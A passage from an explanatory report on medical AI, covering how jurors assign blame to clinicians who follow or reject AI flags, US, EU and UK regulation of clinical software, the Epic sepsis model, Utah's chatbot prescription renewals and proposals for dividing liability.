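We can't tell from this experiment whether the jurors cared about the number of readings or their order. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, could show which mattered. The difference is important in practice because a second full reading takes longer than recording an opinion before opening the AI's result. It is also unknown whether the extra reading reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

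Reading the scan before opening the AI's result may protect both the doctor and the patient, since it is one of the better-supported remedies for automation bias. But a hospital could get the legal benefit without much of the medical one, because a radiologist who glanced at the scan for five seconds first would have the same two entries in the log as one who studied it carefully.

An older experiment that didn't involve AI suggests that jurors take such records seriously. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* describes how Barry and colleagues asked groups of lay people to judge a doctor who hadn't ordered a blood test for prostate cancer. When his notes didn't mention discussing the test's risks and benefits with the patient, 83% found him negligent. One participant explained, "Not documented, not done."

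### Do radiologists follow up flags they don't believe?

If jurors punish radiologists for rejecting correct AI flags, radiologists may order further tests even when they are fairly sure a flag is false. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to cause patients anxiety, discomfort and higher costs.

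In the MASAI trial, recalling everyone in the software's highest-risk group would have brought back about 400 more women, which could be a considerable burden. Some of the extra follow-up would be worthwhile, though, because even a flag that is probably false can justify another scan.

Radiologists have a motive to protect themselves from lawsuits. The average payment in radiology claims from 2010 to 2025 was $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over half said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could find a flag the radiologist rejected years earlier.

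There is much less evidence that they act on this motive. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a bleed detector, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A third of the respondents said the time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits. However, someone can order a scan defensively without believing the tool's flag.

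In the study of lung clots by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year, which could reflect growing fear of lawsuits as well as growing trust. But the share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot hardly changed, and it should have risen if they had been accepting many false flags out of fear. That share doesn't include extra tests ordered just in case, so the study doesn't rule out defensive medicine.

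Doctors differ on whether AI increases their legal risk. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians discussing psychiatric care worried about legal risk if they disagreed with an AI recommendation. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on clinicians' attitudes, reports that physicians in Germany generally expected AI to protect them from liability, for example by improving their records.

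Defensive follow-up is therefore plausible but unproven. A better study would count how many patients had further tests after the radiologist called their scan normal and then saw a flag. If fear of lawsuits were the cause, these tests should be more common where patients can sue more easily.

### How closely do these experiments resemble a trial?

The mock jurors read a short written case and never saw the scan. No expert told them whether a competent radiologist would have noticed the bleed, so they may have treated the AI's flag as their best evidence that the bleed was visible. In a real trial, the radiologist could call an expert to testify that the bleed was too faint to see, and the flag would probably matter less. In the chemotherapy case, an expert for the patient could explain the danger of giving five times the standard dose.

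The participants also decided alone, and deliberation could make the effect of a flag larger. If 73% of people would side with the patient, 12 randomly chosen jurors would start with a majority for the patient about 92% of the time. If only 50% would, that falls to about 39%. A gap of 23 points between individuals could become a gap of over 50 points between juries, if most juries adopt their initial majority's view. But discussion could also shrink the effect, for example if one juror persuaded the others that flags are often false.

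Researchers can test this. In *Diverging Decisions?*, a civil jury experiment that didn't involve AI, mock jurors recorded their own views, deliberated for up to 30 minutes and then gave a group verdict. Repeating the brain-bleed study this way, with an expert for each side, would be much more informative than another online survey.

Lay people are suitable participants for studying juries, but they may pay less attention to an online form than they would in a courtroom. Of the 2,060 people who completed the study by Tobia and colleagues, 693 failed questions that checked whether they had understood the case, though the results held when the researchers included them. More seriously, all this evidence comes from one chemotherapy dose, one brain bleed and one lung cancer. Jurors might react differently to a nurse who changed an insulin dose because the patient hadn't eaten.

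### Blaming hospitals and manufacturers

In the mock trials, participants judged only the clinician. Surveys that mention the manufacturer get mixed answers. In one by the European Society of Radiology, also cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Medical students and house officers' perception, attitude and potential barriers* surveyed 1,346 students and newly qualified doctors in Egypt, and 55.3% said the company behind the AI would be liable.

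Patients seem less interested than physicians in the manufacturer's liability. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* cites research in which most physicians and most patients held the physician liable, but physicians were more likely than patients to also include software vendors and healthcare organisations. This is perhaps unsurprising, since physicians benefit if others share liability. In interviews for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, most patients were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong.

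People do blame hospitals more when AI is involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked about 600 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, to react to an injury caused by medical care. The versions differed in how much the doctor and the AI had each contributed. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of suing:

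| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor's review | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| A doctor who combined the AI's input with an independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| A doctor alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor check the AI's output afterwards did little to protect the hospital. For participants to blame the hospital clearly less than if it had used AI alone, the doctor also had to make an independent assessment. The Brown team found something similar for radiologists. The evidence on lawsuits is weaker, because the difference in legal action between adding an independent assessment and using AI alone could be due to chance.

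Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That presentation would be misleading if the doctors had no time to make their own assessment. The published ratings cover only the hospital's responsibility, so some of the blame the hospital avoids may move to the doctor.

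## What must manufacturers and hospitals do to keep these systems safe?

Manufacturers generally have to satisfy a regulator or an approved assessor that a dosing or scan-reading system is safe before they sell it. Afterwards, they have to report serious injuries. Hospitals have fewer legal duties, although much of a system's safety depends on how they install and check it. Regulators also publish non-binding guidance on how they intend to apply the law.

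| Rule | Who it covers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US device law, amended in December 2016 | Manufacturers | Binding |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Manufacturers | Guidance, issued in January 2026 |
| US rule on discrimination through patient care tools (45 CFR 92.210) | Hospitals and clinics that receive federal money | Binding; duty to look for risks since 1 May 2025 |
| FDA paper on generative AI | Nobody yet | Discussion only; comments closed on 19 October 2026 |
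| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | Binding since May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Adopted in 2024; due to apply from 2 August 2028 |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Manufacturers | Binding; stricter monitoring since June 2025 |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Suppliers and NHS organisations in England | Binding |

### Which software the FDA regulates

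In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from US device law. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list four conditions for the exemption. The software must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals such as the readings from a continuous glucose sensor
- work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines
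- make recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software

Scan-reading software always fails the first condition, so it needs FDA authorisation. An app that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin fails the third because its user is the patient.

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. The agency interprets the third condition as requiring a list of options, so a program that names one treatment is legally a device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.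 Because the program is still legally a device, the FDA could resume enforcement without asking Congress.

This can split one radiology task between regulated and unregulated software. In one of Faruq and Deoras's examples, the FDA would not regulate a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a single suggested diagnosis. If the program also read the image to produce the findings, it would need authorisation. The FDA would also regulate a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the clinician may have too little time to check the reasoning, but not one that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease.

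The policy is less clear about doses. A doctor can check the warfarin equation by hand, and it doesn't analyse images. But if the equation gives 6 mg a day, 5.5 mg may also be reasonable, so it is hard to say that only one dose is "clinically appropriate". Faruq and Deoras's examples include an insulin calculator for patients and a program that picks an antibiotic, but no dose calculator for clinicians.

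The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for the fourth condition. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) says language models can also meet this condition if they let the professional review the basis for their advice. However, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the biased pneumonia models, so software with explanations good enough to exempt it from regulation could still mislead its users.

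### Updates and injury reports

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so retraining a model is slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for testing them and an assessment of their risks.

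If a company wants its mammography program to work with a new make of machine, its plan could require a test on scans from that machine, with sensitivity no lower than on existing machines. If the retrained program passes, the company can release it without a new application. The company couldn't use the plan to make the program detect a different disease. Hospitals need to know about each update because the version they are running may no longer be the one they tested.

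Manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals, but not individual doctors, must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

These rules work better for a pump that stops than for a program that misses a tumour. A program can miss a cancer without malfunctioning, and it may be a year or more before anyone discovers the mistake. The FDA could therefore receive very few reports about a program that misses far more cancers than its maker advertised.

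### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that give medical advice. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In mid-November the agency was still weighing whether it needed a new framework, Bettelheim reported.

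The FDA paper would rank software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of its examples: telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information, while suggesting a cream for poison ivy ranks low. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. Manufacturers might also have to test whether their software doses correctly for kidney function and answers repeated questions consistently, both of which chatbots did badly in the antibiotic study.

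The most important proposal is probably to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, supports this because a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients. That is a real weakness, but monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them, and it protects later patients only if somebody fixes or withdraws the product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but been reluctant to make it, and that it may need new legal powers to require the monitoring.

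Hospitals generally want developers to do the monitoring, while the device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring duties that ignore how risky a product is. Neither hospitals nor developers can do it alone. A developer can compare results across many hospitals, but it needs each hospital to report which patients turned out to have the disease.

For now, the existing rules apply to these products. One such product, Aidoc's First Read, drafts reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that First Read received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in June 2026. The designation can speed up development and review, but it doesn't allow Aidoc to sell the product.

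### Discrimination and compulsory review

The federal rule 45 CFR 92.210 bans discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care, whether the tool is software or a paper chart. Hospitals and clinics that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

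The consortium's warfarin equation is one such tool, because it subtracts a fixed amount for Black and Asian patients. The rule doesn't ban that adjustment outright. A hospital might reduce the risk by testing for the gene variants that are more common in people of African ancestry. The rule is harder to apply to a neural network that reads only images. If such a network misses more cancers in one group of women, the general ban could still apply, but a hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would overlook the network.

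Some states also require a human to review AI's work. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. California has required health insurers since January 2025 to have a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review or requires an independent opinion, so a hurried approval might satisfy either one. The AMA wants physicians to oversee AI whenever it affects patient care, but its policies aren't law.

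### The European Union

Under EU device law, an independent assessor must usually examine software used for diagnosis or treatment decisions before it goes on sale. Closed-loop systems are in the highest risk class. The AI Act will add duties for devices that need this assessment and use AI. A fixed formula written entirely by people probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, so some dosing calculators may not be covered.

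Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Article 26 requires "deployers", which include hospitals, to follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous.

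Hospitals will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is short for breast screening, because MASAI counted cancers that appeared up to two years after a normal scan. Unless other rules require it to keep them longer, a hospital could delete its logs after six months and might then be unable to check whether the software had flagged a cancer that was diagnosed later.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency must comply earlier, from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving most of these requirements into device law, so hospitals can't be sure the duties will ever apply in their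 present form.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still relies on device regulations from 2002. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to monitor their products more actively after sale. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it and companies work out how to test difficult products. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission's advice is due in 2026 and will be binding only if the government turns it into law.

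In England, a standard called DCB0160 requires NHS organisations to assess the risks of new health software before using it. A matching standard, DCB0129, covers the supplier. The hospital must appoint a clinician as its safety officer, record possible hazards and explain how it has controlled them. For a bleed detector, one hazard might be a network fault that stops flags from reaching the radiologist's list, which tests of the software's accuracy wouldn't reveal.

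### What a hospital can do

A hospital can begin by running a system silently, so that it produces results on real patients but staff don't see them. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to do this in Singapore with the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), which estimates the chance that an emergency patient will die. Its developers trained it on records from 224,666 patients at Singapore General Hospital and tested it on another 42,676. SERP predicted deaths within 30 days better than the scale nurses use to decide how urgently each patient needs care.

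The plan is to run SERP silently for six months. If it does well, nurses would use its score to adjust their own rating, and could override it. The team decided against an ordinary randomised trial, partly because getting consent in an emergency is difficult and could delay care. That is a fair objection to randomising individual patients, but a hospital could instead switch the tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks. This could show how nurses react to the score, which a silent test can't do.

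The cut-off also needs careful thought. Under the Singapore plan, the system would suggest moving a patient up one level of urgency for a score of 26 or more out of 59, and down one level for anything lower. Applied literally, this rule would leave almost nobody at the level the nurse first chose. A patient with a broken leg may have a very low risk of dying but still need prompt treatment. Nurses must therefore have the right to override the suggestion, and the hospital would need to train them to recognise such cases.

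Once the system is in use, the hospital should log its output, the software version and cut-off, whether the clinician opened the result, and the reason for any override. Reviewers could then tell whether a clinician rejected a flag or never saw it.

Hospitals also have to watch for drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or software change. Suppose a program flags 20 of the 1,000 mammograms a clinic takes each week. Chance alone would move that number by about four in a typical week, so 35 flags would be a clear warning. But if six women in every 1,000 had cancer, and the program went from flagging 80% of cancers to 60%, the clinic would lose only about one flag a week, too small a change to notice by counting flags. To detect it, the clinic would have to reread a sample of unflagged scans and trace the cancers that appeared later.

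Successful treatment can also make a system look inaccurate. If it correctly warns that a patient is likely to die and doctors save her, the records show a warning and a survivor, just as they would after a false alarm. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also discuss the opposite problem, in which acting on a false alarm helps make it come true.

Someone must also have the authority to switch the system off, ideally under conditions the hospital has agreed in advance. Staff must then be able to work without it.

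### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US company that makes patient-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a sepsis warning model that had no FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an accuracy of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

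At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model but not treated promptly by doctors.

The model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, so its risk score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model scored 0.87 on predictions from the entire stay, but 0.62 on only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A hospital that tested the model the first way could easily have thought it worked well.

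*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Michigan hospital had already turned off the model's alerts in April 2020, when the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model began raising false alarms.

The same model did better in a randomised study in a Cleveland emergency department, which Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022. Patients whose warnings were visible to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner than patients whose warnings were hidden. Having a pharmacist ready to respond may have mattered as much as the model's accuracy. The Michigan findings still stand, but the Cleveland study shows that a hospital can't judge a system by its accuracy alone.

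When Epic overhauled the model in 2022, it reduced the role of antibiotic orders, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. These changes should help, but local training also gives each hospital a slightly different model to test. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA still counts software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm as a device.

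### Utah's automated prescriptions

Most of these safeguards assume that a clinician will review each decision. In January 2026, Utah agreed to a trial that is meant to drop that review. A chatbot from Doctronic asks patients about their health, checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription and decides whether to renew it. The trial is set to last 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The state waived its prescribing rules to allow it.

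The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change the treatment. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) says it covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and anything injected. It therefore doesn't calculate doses or renew injected insulin. It can still harm a patient by renewing a dose that no longer suits them, for example after their kidneys have got worse.

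The trial began with a doctor checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, although early headlines described renewals without doctors. Doctors were still doing these checks in July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In the next phase, doctors would review decisions only afterwards.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 9%. Out of 1,000 requests, an automatic system would have issued about 65 renewals without information a doctor wanted. Most of those patients might have come to no harm.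 But the doctors relied on what the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it hadn't asked about.

The planned test for each class of drug is also fairly small. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in a class before the system handled that class alone. Even if they found no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.2%.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). This is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it can't justify the second. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence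 Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the chatbot should be required to have access to the patient's ordinary medical record, which might supply some of the missing information.

The FDA's position is unclear. It said in January that the trial fell outside its remit, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency later signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Yet Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that the agency's August discussion paper uses prescribing medication as an example of what a fully autonomous device might do. Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

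It is also unclear who would answer for a harmful renewal. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to a physician's standard, but an insurer normally pays only if someone is legally liable. As long as doctors review each renewal, a patient could sue the reviewing doctor for negligence. Without that review, the company is the obvious one to sue, but Mello, quoted by TechTarget, calls the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that licensed clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid the same accountability. The doctor who wrote the original prescription has little control over renewals, because the state told the licensing board that individual physicians couldn't opt out. A doctor who planned to stop a drug at the next appointment might find that the chatbot had already renewed it for 90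 days.

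## How should responsibility be divided?

Responsibility should arguably fall on whoever could reasonably have prevented the harm, and that often isn't the clinician who approved the dose or signed the report. Medical regulators still hold that clinician responsible for the decision. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a clinician can owe a patient an explanation without deserving blame or owing compensation.

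### Control and knowledge

The two usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, go back to Aristotle, who excused people acting under force or out of ignorance. A clinician who relies on a system can fall short on both.

A radiologist isn't excused just because she can't see why a neural network flagged a scan. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, as the philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019. They needed to know how well it worked and whom it might hurt. For a scan-reading system, the equivalent is its error rate on patients like hers and scans from machines like hers. The Swiss radiologists whose software gave lower scores to scans from one make of machine didn't know this at first, which was a much better excuse than the opacity of the software.

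Clinicians may also be unable to check what went into an output. Bettelheim reports an AMA example in which a system bases a plausible treatment recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. In June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy of pressing for decision support that gives physicians information they can understand and evaluate.

Lack of time mainly reduces control. If a hospital schedules 100 mammograms an hour, a radiologist has 36 seconds for each. If she spends an extra two minutes on each of ten doubtful scans, she has about 23 seconds for each of the other 90. She can check any one scan carefully, but she can't check them all, and the hospital decided that when it set the schedule.

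A doctor whose employer requires her to use a system can't choose her tool, but she can usually still reject a particular output. We normally blame people less for what they do under pressure from an employer. But a nurse told to follow the software would still deserve blame for injecting a dose she could see was ten times too high.

People sometimes lose the right to plead ignorance because of an earlier choice. For example, a radiologist who skipped the training session on what the system tends to miss can't fairly use that excuse afterwards.

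The same two conditions apply to the developers and the hospital, and several people can each deserve serious blame for one injury. Or each may have done a little wrong and have a decent excuse, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands". Unlike blame, compensation has to be divided into shares that add up to the patient's loss.

### Gaps, crumple zones and liability sinks

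The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so eventually neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

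This argument fits most current medical systems only loosely. Developers usually train a scan-reading network, freeze it and test that version before selling it. They can predict roughly how many cancers it will miss, such as 12 in every 60, but not which ones. Selling a product with a known error rate is a decision that people control and understand. There may still be a responsibility gap in individual cases. If the company tested the product properly and the radiologist relied on it reasonably, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a missed cancer, but medicine had cases like this long before AI.

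The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people blame someone who had little control. In 2019 she called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the human operator in Elish's examples absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators got much of the blame.

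A clinician can be blamed without being in a crumple zone. The mock jurors who judged a radiologist more harshly when AI had flagged the bleed may have been fair. But they would be making the mistake Elish describes if they blamed her just as much when the hospital had given her no time to look again.

Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues applied a similar idea to the law in 2024. They argued that the usual design, in which AI recommends and a clinician approves, reduces the clinician to checking the software but leaves her legally accountable for the result. Clinicians then become "liability sinks" who are held liable for errors they had little power to prevent. Lawton and colleagues also thought this design wastes what clinicians do best, working out with patients what treatment the patients want.

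The term fits American doctors better than NHS doctors, who rarely pay damages themselves. Patients sue many American doctors personally, though the doctors' insurers usually pay.

The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, published a white paper in 2025 with researchers from York and Bradford. It recommended that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations, at least until product liability law has been revised. This would work better for reading scans than for setting doses. A mammography program can mark a suspicious area without advising a recall, but an insulin program that didn't suggest a dose would be of little use to a nurse.

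### Answering for a signature

The main reply to these arguments is that professionals take on responsibility when they sign. A patient who asks why she received her dose is entitled to an answer, and the person who approved it is the obvious choice to give one. Philosophers call this duty to answer "answerability". Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2015. They proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could close the responsibility gap by agreeing in advance to answer for what the weapon did.

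Holding clinicians to an agreement to take responsibility is fair only if the agreement was reasonably free and informed. A senior radiologist who helped choose the software and has seen its local error rates can make such an agreement, but a nurse who has to press "accept" 40 times a night has agreed to much less.

Regulators mostly hold doctors answerable for how they use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in 2024 that physicians who use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be ready to give their reasons for following or departing from them. Britain's General Medical Council also says that doctors are responsible for the decisions they make when using AI.

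Some statements of this view go too far. Medical Economics quotes Curtis, a speaker on an AMA panel, as saying that physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". A careful doctor can still have a patient who dies, so it is more reasonable to hold her responsible for the decision than for the outcome. Curtis also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do, which suggests that even the strict view depends on doctors knowing enough about the tools.

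A joint framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society is more careful. It makes physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. A doctor can normally control this even if she can't evaluate the software. For example, she can find out whether a frail patient would want an operation, regardless of who or what found the tumour.

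Answerability doesn't determine who should pay for the harm. The nurse in the bedtime insulin example could answer fully by explaining that the dose looked ordinary, but the patient would still have an injury and perhaps a hospital bill.

### Matching responsibility to power

The AMA published several documents on this problem in late 2026. One, released on 13 October, is a framework for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, but its criteria are close to the philosophers' two conditions.

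Later that month, the AMA released a liability framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnity clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of its development and installation is outside their control.

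*AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes a more detailed split. Developers would answer for design, training data, performance claims and disclosure of updates. Hospitals would answer for purchasing, local testing, training and how the system fits into people's work. Clinicians would answer for using the system appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and recording why they relied on it or overrode it. A human would also have to make every final decision about diagnosis and treatment. Taken literally, that would rule out closed-loop insulin pumps, which have helped many patients.

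A list of duties is more useful before an injury than after one. Suppose a developer failed to warn that its program scores one machine's scans too low, the hospital never tested for this, and a tired radiologist overlooked a faint tumour that the program hadn't flagged. Each neglected a duty, but the list doesn't determine how they should split the compensation.

Another approach, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in 1970, is to put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose faulty dose suggestions cause $2 million of injuries a year across a group of hospitals. The developer could halve that by spending $200,000 on better testing, the hospitals by spending $400,000 on monitoring, and clinicians only by rechecking every dose, which would take $3 million of their time. If clinicians had to pay for the injuries, they would have no financial reason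 to recheck, because they would spend $3 million to save $1 million. If the developer had to pay instead, it would spend the $200,000 to save the same amount.

But when a clinician overrides correct advice, she could often have avoided the harm more easily than anyone else, perhaps by looking at the scan again. A rule that works well for one kind of error can therefore work badly for the other.

### What each proposal would do

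None of the main proposals pays anyone when a clinician follows a correct output or overrides a wrong one, because nobody is injured. They differ in the other two cases:

| Proposal | She followed a wrong output | She overrode a correct output | Who has most reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clinician responsibility | Clinician pays | Clinician pays | Clinicians |
| Shield for clinicians | Manufacturer pays if the patient can prove a defect | Possibly nobody, depending on how the law is worded | Manufacturers |
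| Hospital liability | Hospital pays | Hospital pays | Hospitals |
| Strict manufacturer liability | Manufacturer pays | Clinician or hospital pays if negligent | Manufacturers |
| No-fault compensation | A fund pays | A fund pays | Nobody, unless contributions depend on safety |

### Full responsibility for clinicians

Making clinicians liable for both kinds of error gives them a strong reason to think about each case. It is also simple, because the patient knows whom to sue. But clinicians can't fix a badly chosen cut-off, however careful they are, and the people who can fix it would have less reason to do so.

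Holding clinicians fully responsible would also strengthen their existing motives to protect themselves, by following up flags they have good reason to think are false or by using a dosing system only when it agrees with them.

### A shield for clinicians

The AMA wants new laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the policy would also hold organisations responsible for products they make doctors use, and require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The position has hardened somewhat since 2025, when the AMA asked the federal government for "appropriately apportioned" liability and limits on what physicians owe for AI errors.

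The policy also covers overrides. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* says the AMA's delegates voted on 9 November to seek protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. Physicians could therefore have some protection in both cases where patients are injured.

How much a law protects clinicians who reject AI advice depends on its wording. A narrow law could establish that rejecting the advice isn't in itself negligent. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag would still be liable if a competent colleague would have seen the bleed without any software. This rule seems fair and would reduce the pressure to follow up every flag. A broader law could make her immune whenever she had rejected the software's advice, which would protect careless readings simply because software was in use.

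The phrase "as intended" causes a different problem, because manufacturers write the instructions. If the label required a radiologist to read the full images, but she relied on the absence of a flag and missed a bleed, she arguably didn't use the product as intended, so the shield might not cover her. If manufacturers had to pay whenever the shield applied, they would also have a reason to write instructions that few people could follow, such as "verify every dose independently".

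Patients could lose the most if the law shields doctors from liability. If the doctor is protected and either the patient can't prove a defect or federal law blocks her claim against the manufacturer, she may get no compensation. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help her if the manufacturer wasn't liable. A fairer law would shield the doctor only when the patient could claim from someone else.

Shielding doctors from liability might help patients as well as doctors. Physicians surveyed by AMA (2026) ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions needed to build their trust in AI. If fear of lawsuits keeps doctors from using a system that doses insulin better than they do, their patients are worse off.

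### Liability for hospitals

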